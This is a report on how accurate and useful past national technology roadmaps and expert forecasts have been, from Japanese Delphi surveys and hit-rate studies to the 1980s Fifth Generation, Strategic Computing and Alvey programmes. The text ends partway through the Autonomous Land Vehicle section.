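# How accurate and useful national technology roadmaps have been, and what this means for AI strategy

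## What a technology roadmap is and how to judge one

A technology roadmap is a published plan that gives dates for the technical steps expected or wanted on the way to a goal. Engineers at the American space agency NASA drew an early one in 1963. Firms and then whole industries took up the practice, and governments now publish roadmaps for energy, supercomputers, chips and artificial intelligence (AI). Many of the dates in the older plans have passed, so those plans can be compared with what happened. Governments are now spending heavily on AI plans whose dates are mostly still in the future, and the record of the older plans is some guide to how far to rely on them.

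The checking is harder than it sounds, because a roadmap usually mixes several kinds of statement and each kind fails in its own way.

### Forecasts, targets and commitments

A forecast is what its author expects to happen by a given date, while a target is what its author wants to happen by then, whether or not it is likely. A target becomes a commitment when a named body has promised money or action to meet it.

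Suppose a country has 10 units of some technology in 2020. "The country will probably have 100 units in 2030" is a forecast. "The country should have 100 units in 2030" is a target. "The energy ministry will spend two billion to bring the country to 100 units in 2030" is a commitment, and "a pilot plant in 2022, a factory in 2025, 100 units in 2030" is a very short roadmap. If the country has 60 units in 2030, the forecast was wrong. The country also missed the target, but if the minister set it to attract investors, and the country would have had only 20 units without it, the target served its purpose. The ministry kept its commitment if it spent the two billion.

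Car fuel economy shows the difference between a forecast and a target. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, a review of old predictions by the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, includes a 1977 forecast that the average American car would do 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000. *Fundamentals of Technology Roadmapping* (Garcia and Bray, 1997), a manual from the US government's Sandia laboratories, uses 60 miles per gallon by 2000 and 80 by 2005 as sample targets for an energy-efficient vehicle. The two figures for 2000 don't contradict each other, because the forecast describes the cars people would be driving, while the target describes a car for engineers to aim at.

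People often confuse forecasts, plans and goals. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter in an OTexts textbook, says that managers too often set goals with no plan for reaching them and no forecast of whether they are realistic. *Background paper on Technology Roadmaps (TRMs)*, written by Londo, More and colleagues for a United Nations climate committee, likewise separates forecasts, which are descriptive, from roadmaps, which are normative. A roadmap starts from a future that somebody wants and works out the steps towards it. The paper's working definition also requires stakeholders to commit to their part in the work. *Roadmapping Roadmapping* (Phaal, Chaskel and colleagues, 2024) defines a roadmap as "a structured visual chronology of strategic intent". Both definitions would exclude many national strategies, which have dates and goals but no chart and few firm commitments. The broader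 definition above includes them because governments and firms still rely on them.

A milestone is a dated intermediate result used to check progress towards a target. The horizon of a forecast is the time between its publication and the date it covers. Garcia and Bray put the usual horizon of an industry roadmap at 10 to 15 years or more, with intermediate points every three to five years. Input targets are set for resources, such as money, chips or electrical power, and outcome targets for results, such as a capability, a market share or a drop in accidents. A government can meet all its input targets without achieving the outcome it wanted.

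### From firms to governments

Management scholars long traced roadmapping to Motorola, which worked on it from the mid-1970s and whose staff described it in a journal in 1987. Kerr and Phaal, in *Technology roadmapping*, found older cases in the archives. One is a NASA chart from 1963, a grid of nine boxes that runs from Earth orbit to the Moon and the planets in one direction, and from unmanned probes to regular manned flights in the other. The chart has no dates, but the engineers who presented it said a lunar base would probably come in the second half of the 1970s and manned flights to Mars or Venus "probably post-1980". In 1967 Boeing charted how scientific instruments might develop over Mars missions in 1973, 1975, 1977 and 1979. The US Air Force had a roadmap for digital flight control by 1973, and the Department of Energy and its laboratories were drawing similar charts later in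 the decade.

At Motorola, the roadmap for a product line had eight parts, including a forecast of technical performance, an allocation of engineers and money, and a "minority report" for promising ideas that had no powerful backer. The paper describing Motorola's process suggested that the discipline of making a roadmap could be worth more than the finished document, and later writers on roadmaps repeat the point.

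Industries began making roadmaps next, and the best-known example is the American semiconductor roadmap of 1992. Governments first sponsored roadmaps and later wrote their own. Kerr and Phaal report that Industry Canada, a government department, co-sponsored 40 roadmaps between 1995 and 2011, with more than 2,700 companies taking part, and that Japan's economy ministry has published its own since 2005. According to the foreword to *Energy Technology Roadmaps* (2014), the International Energy Agency's guide for countries and companies, the agency had completed 20 global energy roadmaps since 2008.

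In a firm, the people who order a roadmap are often the people who will use it, and they control the budget. O'Sullivan, Phaal and Featherston (2021), in *Agile Roadmapping*, point out that a government often orders one for other bodies, such as research agencies, with their own purposes. Londo and colleagues add that policy roadmaps tend to have broader and sometimes vaguer objectives, because the money and people belong to many independent parties. A ministry can therefore publish a good roadmap that doesn't change what anyone does.

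### Three measures of error

If a claim has a number and a date, there are three ways to state how far off it was. The imaginary country, for example, planned to go from 10 units in 2020 to 100 in 2030, but reached 60.

The error in level is the gap on the due date. Here it is 40%.

The error in growth rate is the difference between the target and actual yearly growth rates. Growing tenfold in ten years takes 25.9% a year, because 1.259 to the tenth power is about 10. Growing sixfold takes 19.6%, so the country's yearly growth was 6.3 percentage points below the target.

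The error in date is how late the country reaches the target. At 19.6% a year, 60 units become 100 after ln(100/60) ÷ ln(1.196) ≈ 2.85 years, so the country would reach the target about three years late. This assumes that growth continues at the same rate, which nobody can know in 2030. A more cautious scorer can instead measure how far behind the plan the country already is in 2030. The plan called for 60 units after 7.8 years, and the country took ten, a lag of 2.2 years.

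These measures can give very different impressions of the same plan. If a quantity doubles every year, a plan that comes out 50% short is only one year late. In a slow field, a small shortfall can mean a long delay. If a plan to go from 10 to 12 in ten years reaches 11, it is only 8% short, but at that pace reaching 12 would take another nine years. Errors in growth also compound, so over twenty years instead of ten, the same two growth rates would leave the imaginary country 64% short.

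The hit rate is the share of dated claims that came true by their date, within a stated tolerance. It has the same problem, because the country's plan counts as a hit if the tolerance is three years but clearly misses if the tolerance is 10% of the target level.

### Why an accurate plan can be useless and a wrong one useful

A roadmap's statements are accurate if they match reality, and useful if they help the people who rely on them make better decisions.

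Sometimes a plan comes true because people believed it. A lens maker has little reason to develop a new lens for 2028 unless the makers of the matching machines and materials will be ready that year, and a shared date gives all of them a reason to start. Garcia and Bray note that companies may be able to develop a technology by pooling their resources when it would cost one company too much or take it too long. Roadmaps can also bring in money. Robert Galvin, Motorola's chief executive, listed among their merits that they "attract resources from business and government" (quoted by Kerr and Phaal). If a date holds for such reasons, it is poor evidence of foresight because the roadmap helped to bring it about, but the roadmap may still have been very useful to the lens maker.

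Publishing a roadmap can also prevent its predictions from coming true. If a government announces that its shipyards will take half the world market in ten years, other governments may respond with subsidies and tariffs that hold the share to a third. A warning that electricity demand will exceed supply in 2030 will prove false if the country's utilities believe it and build more power stations, but it may still have been the most valuable part of the roadmap.

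Some plans have bad dates but a good list of obstacles. In 1976 the aircraft maker Lockheed studied for NASA how to bring remotely piloted aircraft (drones) to civil customers between 1980 and 1985. The United States had no general rules for small commercial drones until 2016. But Lockheed's chart, which Kerr and Phaal reproduce, had separate elements for certification, regulation and insurance, and these would have helped a reader prepare more than the dates. Guides to roadmapping recommend such a list. Garcia and Bray, for example, want every report to include the "show-stoppers", the factors that will make the plan fail if nobody deals with them.

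Predictions of broad trends can hold up in the same way. In *Science in 2006, Revisited*, Branscomb (2003) reviewed a piece he had written about 17 years earlier imagining the science of 2006. All his specific predictions had turned out wrong, but four trends he had predicted were under way, including the rising capital cost of research. Predicting such trends can help a body that funds laboratories, though it is easier to be right about a trend because it is predicted without a set date.

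How useful a plan was depends on what would have happened without it. The imaginary country ended up with 60 units. If it would have reached 55 anyway, the plan added 5. If it would have stuck at 20, the plan added 40. If it would have reached 75 because firms would have chosen a better design than the one in the plan, the plan did harm. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the plan, so the evidence has to come from weaker sources, such as the trend before the plan, similar countries that had none, or budgets and contracts that refer to it. These all leave room for argument, so most judgements of usefulness deserve less confidence than judgements of accuracy.

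### Traps in scoring

The most common problem is vague wording. Londo and colleagues reviewed more than 150 public roadmaps on climate technologies (159, according to the UNFCCC, the UN climate convention) and found that almost half lacked basics such as a clear vision or target. Open Philanthropy's review of older forecasts includes a 1972 claim that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, which is easy to check. It is harder to check a 1964 claim that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, because nobody defined how reliable the forecasts had to be. NASA's forecast of a manned flight to Mars "post-1980" is worse still, because it has no end date and so can never be proved wrong.

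Precise claims can also mislead if they are easy to get right. *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, an online summary of one attempt to score well-known forecasters, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100% and attributes the score to his very conservative predictions and his habit of betting against other people's bad ones. A hit rate needs to be compared with a baseline, such as what extending the existing trend would have predicted. Open Philanthropy found that this kind of comparison was impossible for most old forecasting exercises.

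Authors also drop targets without notice. Roadmaps are meant to be revised, and the International Energy Agency expects an update every two to five years. But if a target for 2030 moves to 2035 in the next edition and disappears from the one after, no edition records it as missed. Scoring each edition against its own dates solves this problem. Organizations can also forget their plans entirely. Kerr and Phaal found good roadmaps from the early 1980s in the files of the engineering company Rockwell, but an article about Rockwell Automation reported that the company had no formal process for managing technology in 1995.

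Often only a plan's sponsor has the data to evaluate it, and the sponsor has an interest in the result. Motorola used its own models to estimate that roadmapping had gained it more than half a billion dollars, but the estimate depends on the company's assumptions about what it would have earned otherwise. More often, nobody evaluates the plan at all. As far as Open Philanthropy could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies, or paid by the same funders, ever went back to check them. It would help if plans stated the limits of their evidence from the start, but O'Sullivan and colleagues observe that government roadmaps rarely do. By contrast, a 1978 federal plan for solar heating had sections headed "Problems, Uncertainties, Dissenting Views".

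The last trap is relying on unrepresentative cases. *Public-Domain Roadmaps* (Phaal, 2011) lists more than 2,000 roadmaps, on everything from catalysts to asphalt. Hardly anyone remembers most of them, and the few that people do remember tend to be great successes or great embarrassments. Writers choose examples from one group or the other depending on whether they think long-range forecasting works. Most of the plans in the following sections are also famous, so they can show how a plan helps or misleads, but not how often. Large samples of forecasts and their hit rates are better evidence of that.

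### Five questions for every case

1. What did the authors claim, and for when? This includes whether they were forecasting, setting a target or making a commitment.
2. What happened, in the units the authors used?
3. In which direction did the error run? Readers can correct for plans that are always late, but not for plans that are early and late at random.
4. Who used the plan? The intended audience and the actual users may be different people.
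5. Which decision did it change? A budget line, a contract or a cancelled project counts for more here than praise from the sponsor.

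## Expert technology forecasts since the 1960s and their hit rates

Researchers have counted how many predictions came true in several large sets of old technology forecasts. The hit rates range from 14% to 76%, and much of the spread comes from differences in the counting rules.

### A hundred forecasts for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organization, published *The Year 2000*, which became a founding text of professional futurism. It lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely before the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight experts with industrial and academic backgrounds to rate each forecast on a five-point scale: 1 for a truly remarkable prediction that came true, 2 for a good one that came true, 3 for "not yet", 4 for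 wrong, and 5 for "What were they thinking?" (reproduced in Muehlhauser (2016), *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

About 45 of the 100 forecasts passed. The rule is strict. If seven judges give a forecast a 2 and the eighth gives it a 3, the average is 2.125 and the forecast fails. It would pass if one of the seven gave it a 1 instead. The judges also disagreed a good deal, especially over vague entries such as new techniques for keeping fit.

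Albright sorted the list into nine fields and found that about 80% of the forecasts in computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. The judges gave some of their highest ratings to the forecasts of cheap high-capacity communication around the world, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts straight to people's homes. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining ranked near the bottom.

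It's hard to say whether 45% is a good score, because nobody in 1967 asked other experts to rate the same list. The best available comparison is with Kahn and Wiener's own confidence. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on the list, which Muehlhauser takes to mean that they expected at least 90 of the 100 items to happen. They were overconfident even on a milder reading he considers, in which each item had perhaps a 65 to 90% chance. A firm that took "very likely" at face value would have done well in computing and badly in almost every other field.

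### Japan's surveys since 1971

Japan's government has used Delphi surveys to ask thousands of experts when they expect technological developments to happen. In a Delphi survey, experts give their estimates, see a summary of the group's anonymous answers, and then answer again. The RAND Corporation, an American research organization, proposed the method in the 1950s to forecast how technology would affect warfare, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023). Japan published its first national survey in 1971 and has repeated it about every five years. NISTEP, the government's science policy institute, has run it since the fifth survey in 1992.

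*Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes the procedure, in which panels of specialists write several hundred short statements called topics, such as "Development of an HIV vaccine". Respondents say how important each topic is and when they expect it to come true, and the published date is the median answer. The second round mostly makes the answers more alike. *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight* (Yokoo and Koshiba) found that it pushed the forecast date two or three years later for about a fifth of the topics and narrowed the range of dates for about half. Agreement doesn't make the forecasts accurate, though, and a median can hide a minority view that turns out to be right.

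For example, the 1971 survey gave 2000 as the date for cloning laboratory animals from body cells. In the 1997 survey, the experts expected practical cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep just after the experts had answered. In the Japanese original of her article (2010), Yokoo concludes that the 1971 date showed little more than that about half the experts thought cloning would eventually be possible.

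Later expert panels have sorted the old topics into fully realized, partly realized and not realized. The Institute for Future Engineering, which works with NISTEP on the surveys, published a study of realization rates in 2011, *科学技術予測調査の実現率に関する調査*. It compared how the topics stood roughly 20 years after each survey.

| Survey | Topics | Year of check | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
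|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 644 | 1989 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 656 | 1994 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 800 | 1999 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 1,071 | 2004 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
| 1992 | 1,149 | 2009 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

Usually, about 70% of a survey's topics are fully or partly realized. *Shaping the Future* (Cuhls, 2016) gives 69, 68, 73 and 66% for the first four surveys. The institute's latest check, *未来科学技術の実現状況調査* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the surveys of 1992 to 2001 and again found about 70%.

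That figure depends heavily on topics counted as partly realized, which means that some of their contents came true, or that they came true on one reading but not on another. The 2023 check had a subcategory for topics with an unclear definition that had come true "to some extent". In 2009 the panels decided that several topics from 1992 had been partly realized more than five years early, including artificial intelligence that imitates the brain's thought process and a balance in the earth's heat budget brought about by human effort. The 70% is therefore a generous estimate of how many topics came true. The main review of the first five surveys also didn't compare the expected year with the actual one, because the actual year is often hard to determine, so the figure doesn't measure how accurate the predicted dates were.

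The fall in full realization, from 28% to 10%, may reflect changes in the survey topics rather than worse forecasting. According to the Institute for Future Engineering, topics about technology coming into wide use rose from 19% of the total in 1971 to 27% in 1992. Wide use depends on society as well as engineering, and panels that can't decide whether it has happened tend to choose "partly". The share of topics that experts expected to be realized soon fell from 24% to under 2%, so many of the 1992 topics weren't yet due in 2009.

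Topics on the environment, safety, health and the life sciences had the highest realization rates if partial realization counts, and information technology had the highest rate of full realization. Transport and energy had the lowest rates. Technical difficulty was the most common reason for failure, cited by panels for more than three quarters of the unrealized health topics. Cost mattered more in energy, construction, space and other fields that need large investments. In communications, the panels blamed the arrival of a different technology for about 30% of the unrealized topics from 1987 and 1992.

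Surveys can correctly predict a need but not the technology that will meet it. Experts in the 1971 survey expected a worldwide system for booking travel and hotels by 1980, and those in the 1992 survey expected people to search electronic libraries remotely by 2005. The internet now provides both, though these survey topics didn't mention it. The experts in the 1992 survey also expected an international network based on ISDN, a digital telephone standard, by 2004, but the internet overtook it. A ministry could have used these surveys to prepare for networked services, but a telephone company that used them to choose its equipment could have made an expensive mistake.

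Some forecast dates were too early and others too late. In each survey from 1977 to 1992, experts expected doctors to be able to stop cancer from spreading in about 15 to 20 years, and the 2010 survey moved the date again, to 2023 for a drug and 2032 for general use. But the 1992 survey also had 46 life-science topics with forecast dates after 2009, and by the end of 2009 the panels considered 29 of them at least partly realized.

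Cuhls argues that counting hits is the wrong test of these surveys because a government that reads a forecast may decide to drop the technology. She also gives an example of a survey changing a decision. In 1972, ministries used the results to signal to companies that they should back the fax machine. Few examples are this specific, and by 2016 an official evaluation reported that policymakers didn't know about the surveys.

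Other countries copied the method. Germany repeated the 1992 survey with its own experts, and Britain ran a Delphi survey in the mid-1990s as part of its Technology Foresight programme. *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the British experts' estimates. The advantage of Japan's long series is that readers can follow the date for a single topic from one survey to the next and see which dates keep changing.

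### Forecasts scored by their dates

The lowest hit rates come from a study that required forecasts to get the date roughly right. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) drew on a project that analysed 300 technology forecasts for the Pentagon's research office. The study counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast horizon before or after the predicted year. For example, a technology predicted in 1990 to arrive in 2000 had to arrive between 1997 and 2003.

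By this rule, about 38 to 39% of forecasts with horizons of up to ten years succeeded, compared with only 14% of longer ones. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule allows more error at longer horizons, such as six years either way for a 20-year forecast.

Of the nine attributes that Fye and colleagues tested, only the horizon and the method made a statistically significant difference. Quantitative methods, which usually fit a curve to past data and extend it, beat qualitative ones. Expert forecasts had the largest number of predicted events that eventually happened, so the team concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen and quantitative methods are best for predicting when. Some of the quantitative methods' advantage may come from the questions they are used on, since nobody can fit a curve to a technology that doesn't exist yet. Forecasts in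 government documents needed more interpretation than others but did about as well.

The errors ran early as often as late, so planners can't correct for them by adding a few years.

Mullins, one of the co-authors, later led a similar study for Open Philanthropy, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018). It examined 423 forecasts with horizons of ten years or more, from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000. They covered population, the economy, energy and the environment as well as technology. Forecasts that extended trends were again more accurate than expert opinion, and economic forecasts were the least accurate. Forecasts looking more than 20 years ahead were no less accurate than those looking ten years ahead, and forecasts at every horizon beat an uninformed guess. Together, the two studies suggest that accuracy drops within the first decade or so and then levels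 off. This conclusion is tentative because the second study covered many subjects besides technology.

### Military forecasts for 2020

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, got a much better result at horizons that should have been the hardest. They chose five sources published between 1990 and 2000 that described how armies would fight in 2020, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a thriller by an army intelligence officer. From these they took 81 statements, such as "A tank munition will be laser-guided".

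Ten senior US Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). A statement scored 1 if, by 2020, any developed country had a prototype that had passed its tests, a product on sale or a system in use, even experimentally. Where the scientists disagreed, Kott and Perconti chose the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best.

The 81 statements scored 0.76 on average. The hit rate was 81% (66 statements) if a score of 0.5 counts as a hit, and 73% (59 statements) if it doesn't. The 38 statements about gathering, processing and disrupting information averaged 0.87, while the 43 about weapons, protection and vehicles averaged 0.65. This gap is probably not due to chance, although the evidence is weaker if half-true statements count as misses. Statements about sensors scored highest, at 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible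 targets scored lowest, at 0.50.

Kott and Perconti point to two other long-range studies with similar results. One is Albright's figure for computing. The other dates from 1981, when experts predicted that nine of 18 scenarios for mental health care would happen by 2011 and that the other nine would not. They were right about 13 (72%), while tossing a coin would have given nine correct predictions on average.

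### Why the hit rates differ

Suppose someone predicted in 1990 that armies would use robotic scout vehicles in 2010. One army tries a few in 2001, but no army uses them routinely by 2018. Kott and Perconti's rule counts this as a hit because experimental use before the predicted date is enough. The 30% rule requires the event to happen between 2004 and 2016, so the forecast fails whether the scorer counts the 2001 trial or waits for routine use. A Japanese panel would probably call it partly realized, which would place it among the 70% of forecasts counted as successful.

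The rule for counting a forecast as realized can change the hit rate more than the quality of the forecasting does. In Japan's 1992 survey, the hit rate after 17 years is 10% if only fully realized topics count and 68% if partly realized ones are included.

A forecast that a technology will exist is much easier to fulfil than a forecast that it will be widely used. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true, because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be common by then did not. Kott and Perconti deliberately didn't measure use, because armies often don't buy a weapon until they need it. Leaving use out suits a laboratory choosing what to research, but a general who wants to know what an opponent will have on the battlefield needs a stricter test.

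The judges' interests may also have affected the hit rates. Kott and Perconti both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory, which has to decide which long-term research to fund, and NISTEP organized the checks of its own surveys. These judges had some reason to be lenient when deciding what a vague forecast meant, though there is no sign that anyone cheated.

Finally, the studies scored different selections of forecasts. Kott and Perconti left out vague statements, which probably raised the score. They also deleted the forecasters' caveats, turning "possible, if research goes well" into a plain prediction, which may have lowered the score. Mullins's team could verify only 435 of the 761 forecasts it considered clear enough to assess, and easily verified forecasts may not be typical. Some topics in Japan's surveys compete with each other, so not all of them could come true.

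Kott and Perconti also warn that their study leaves out technologies that nobody predicted. The other hit rates have the same gap, because a hit rate covers only the predictions people made.

The stricter hit rates, roughly two in five for forecasts up to ten years ahead and one in seven for longer ones, are the better starting point for planning around a date. The rates of 70% and above are a fairer guide to whether a line of research is likely to produce results.

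### Computing forecasts and AI

Forecasts about computing were more accurate than those about other technologies in all of these studies that compare technologies. Computing had the highest hit rate of Albright's nine fields and the most fully realized topics in the Japanese forecasts, and the military forecasts were more accurate for information systems than for physical ones. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, though they couldn't explain why from their data.

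Albright's plausible explanation is that computers had been getting steadily more capable and cheaper before 1967 and continued to do so for decades. Lower costs let more people experiment, and their work kept the trend going. "Widespread business use of computers" was a good forecast because the machines already existed and mainly needed to become cheaper and better.

Some AI forecasts also extend a trend, such as how much computing power a given sum will buy in five years. The record gives some reason to trust these as long as the trend holds, but much less reason to trust a date for a new capability, unless someone has measured how that capability improves with computing power and can extend the curve. Otherwise the date is an expert's guess about a breakthrough, and Yokoo considers Delphi surveys generally unsuited to predicting those. Even within computing, the experts of 1992 expected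 better checking methods to make large programs quick to write and free of errors by 2009, but the panel that reviewed this topic marked it as unrealized because of technical difficulty.

The Japanese surveys also show how experts' attention to AI has risen and fallen. Kishimoto and Tomizawa of NISTEP searched all twelve for topics that mention AI, in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移* (2025). They found 13 in the 1987 survey, 14 in 1992, 10 in 1997, 5 and 1 in the next two surveys, and none in 2010. The number then rose to 6 in 2015, 29 in 2019 and 44 in 2025. A keyword search misses topics that describe AI in other words, but the pattern follows the booms in AI research, with a delay of a few years because the panels choose topics well before publication. Kishimoto and Tomizawa date the latest boom from 2010, so a ministry that used that year's survey to set research priorities would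 have found no topic that mentioned AI as the boom began.

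## The machine-intelligence programmes of the 1980s in Japan, the United States and Britain

In the early 1980s three governments began funding research on computers that could reason, see and understand speech. Japan started in 1982, and the American and British programmes were partly reactions to Japan's. The researchers met many of their technical targets, but little of the technology was used in the form the planners had expected.

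### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented the Fifth Generation project at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981. Engineers counted four earlier generations of computers, built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and then much denser chips. MITI wanted the fifth to be distinguished by its ability to draw conclusions from stored knowledge and deal with people in ordinary language. The project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost about 54 billion yen. A new institute called ICOT carried it out under the computer scientist Kazuhiro Fuchi, with researchers on loan from the big Japanese electronics companies.

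Fuchi's team committed at the start to logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Suppose the facts are that Aiko is Ben's mother and Ben is Chie's father, and the rule is that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The computer can then name Aiko as Chie's grandparent without being told which steps to take. Each use of a rule is a logical inference, and the project measured speed in inferences per second. To get enough speed, ICOT planned parallel inference machines, computers with hundreds of processors designed to make many inferences at once.

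Japan's speed target was 100 million to one billion inferences per second. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history of the American programme, describes a draft plan of May 1983 that put the logic machines of the day at about 10,000 inferences per second. Japan was therefore aiming for at least a 10,000-fold improvement in ten years. The 1981 proposals also had targets for applications, including a translation system with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that would get 90% of the work right and leave the rest to people.

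By 1992 ICOT had reached the bottom of the speed range, with a peak above 100 million inferences per second. It had five experimental parallel machines, the largest with 512 processors. It had also written the programming language KL1, an operating system, and trial programs that proved theorems, reasoned about legal cases and compared proteins. ICOT did much worse on its application targets. It narrowed its work to the core machines and software after the first few years, and did not deliver the translator described in the 1981 proposals.

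Few people outside the project used the results, mainly because of technical lock-in, which happens when a project has built so much on an early technical choice that it can't easily switch when a better option appears. ICOT chose special hardware for logic programs. Meanwhile, the makers of ordinary microprocessors sold them in huge numbers and spent the income on faster ones, and by the end of the decade an ordinary workstation could run logic programs at a competitive speed for less money. But ICOT's software was in KL1, which ran only on ICOT's own machines until the researchers produced a version for ordinary computers in a follow-up project after 1992.

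KL1 lacked automatic search, one of the main attractions of logic programming. Prolog, the best-known logic language, automatically goes back and tries another rule when one leads nowhere. That is hard to combine with hundreds of processors working at once, so KL1's designers gave it up to keep the project's commitment to parallel machines. Programmers who needed the search had to write it themselves.

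Faster inference also didn't remove the need for people to write the facts and rules. This was a problem everywhere for expert systems, which use hand-written rules to imitate a specialist's decisions. Roland and Shiman report that even Edward Feigenbaum, the American who did most to develop expert systems, conceded that the first generation had proved narrow and brittle.

The evaluators who reviewed the project in 1992 praised its research. The press and much of the computer industry called it a commercial failure, and MITI was by then offering the software free to anyone. Fuchi and his colleagues answered that the aim had been basic research. The government had paid for the project because companies wouldn't fund work so far from a product, and many young researchers had trained there.

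This defence is fair for the machines, which ICOT always described as prototypes, but weaker for the translator and the other applications, which had brought the project much of its fame. A computer company that read the 1981 proposals as a forecast of what customers would buy in 1992 would have made a serious mistake.

### How the Japanese plan moved rivals' budgets

Foreign governments had to respond to the plan long before anyone could check whether it would work. Japanese companies had already taken much of the market for cars, televisions and memory chips, so a Japanese plan for AI looked credible. In 1983 Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation*, which argued that Japan was about to take over another American invention. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a committee of the House of Representatives.

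A programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds long-range research for the American military, gained the most from this. In April 1983 Anthony Battista, a senior staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that the administration seemed indifferent to the Japanese threat. Cooper was asking for $50 million to start a computing programme, and Battista recommended spending substantially more.

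Cooper didn't share the alarm about Japan, which he and other DARPA officials had visited and come back from believing that the Japanese were well behind in AI and on the wrong path. He still used the threat to argue for the programme. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," he later told Roland and Shiman, adding that he had gone to Japan specifically to collect material for the argument. Congress approved the programme that December.

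It's hard to say how much of the money was due to Japan. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had his own plan in September 1982, and the Reagan administration was already raising military spending. The Japanese plan probably made the American programme larger and quicker to pass, but may not have been necessary for it. The Japanese plan also helped to inspire American companies to set up a joint research venture, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, in January 1983. By 1985 it had 21 members and a research budget of nearly $70 million, and Congress had reduced the antitrust risks of such ventures.

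Britain sent a delegation to the Tokyo conference, and the government then asked a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom for a response. The Alvey programme began in 1983 and spent about £350 million over roughly five years, of which the government paid £200 million and industry the rest. It covered chips, software engineering, knowledge-based systems and how people interact with computers.

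In the official evaluation, published in 1991, researchers from the universities of Sussex and Manchester found that Alvey had got rival firms and universities to work together and had produced a good deal of sound research, but hadn't achieved ministers' aim of making the British computer industry more competitive. The programme funded research only up to the point where companies would start competing. It left them to turn the results into products, and many didn't. Alvey therefore did well on its inputs and technical milestones but missed its outcome target.

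The American and British governments spent large sums responding to a Japanese plan that largely missed its application targets. For an official in 1983, whether budget holders believed Japan might succeed mattered more than whether it would. Governments again responded to each other's national AI plans after 2016.

### Three applications chosen for Congress

DARPA's *Strategic Computing*, dated 28 October 1983, set out a ten-year programme and put the cost of the first five years at about $600 million. It described three military applications: an autonomous land vehicle to scout for the army, a "pilot's associate" to advise fighter pilots, and a battle-management system to help naval commanders plan. These applications needed capabilities such as vision, speech recognition and expert systems, which in turn needed new computer designs and the chips to build them. DARPA expected each application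 to "pull" the development of these technologies, because engineers would know what the vehicle or the cockpit required.

The plan gave reasons for the three choices. An application had to offer a large military gain, make demanding but feasible use of the new technology, and help produce a mix that involved all three services. Roland and Shiman show that the need for money was at least as important. Kahn had wanted to fund a broad base of research and let uses emerge. He compared demanding specific results to asking the explorers Lewis and Clark to describe what they would find before they set out. Cooper accepted much of this but didn't think he could sell it to Congress, so he insisted on recognizable products with dates. While Kahn was in hospital in September 1983, Cooper had Lynn Conway, a newly recruited computer scientist, rewrite the plan around applications.

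Kahn then asked specialists around the country to supply the dates and told them to be ambitious without promising the impossible. He disliked the result so much that he insisted it carry no author's name.

Even the choice of vehicle had little to do with what would best test machine vision. Kahn first proposed an underwater craft, which would have few obstacles to avoid. The navy was already doing similar research in secret, so DARPA switched to a land vehicle for the army. The switch made the vision problem far harder.

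The plan's dates, such as "80 km/h by 1990", were targets. According to the plan, the charts could change as opportunities arose, and DARPA had set budgets for only the first three years. But a reader would take such a date for a forecast or a commitment, and Congress had reason to treat the dates as firmer than targets.

Two members of a Pentagon advisory panel objected in 1984, after the programme had begun, because they doubted that AI was ready for these uses. They were Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, the president of the research company MITRE. Brooks recommended building on small, powerful microcomputers instead, because companies were already improving them for the commercial market. His advice has proved better than either government's plan, and the same improvement in microcomputers made ICOT's special machines unattractive.

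### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA awarded the contract for the vehicle to the aerospace company Martin Marietta in August 1984. The vehicle was an eight-wheeled box, nine feet wide and ten feet high, with a video camera and later a laser scanner that measured distances. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the speeds in the 1983 plan and the speeds the vehicle reached.

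| Setting | Planned | Achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Road, 1985 | up to 10 km/h | 3 km/h on average over 1 km |
| Road, 1986 | avoid fixed objects about 100 m apart | 10 km/h over 4 km; avoided obstacles in 1987 |
| Road, 1987 | between the 1985 and 1990 figures | top speed of 20 km/h |
| Road, 1990 | 80 km/h | DARPA had cancelled the vehicle |
| Off road, 1987 | up to 5 km/h | 3.5 to 5 km/h |
| Off road, 1989 | up to 10 km/h | DARPA had cancelled the vehicle |

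The result for 1985 is less clear than it appears in the table. The 3 km/h run took place in May. Roland and Shiman say the vehicle also passed a test in November, which required 10 km/h on a straight road and 3 km/h round a sharp bend, though it behaved erratically. If so, it only just met the first target, and was a year late by the National Research Council's dates.

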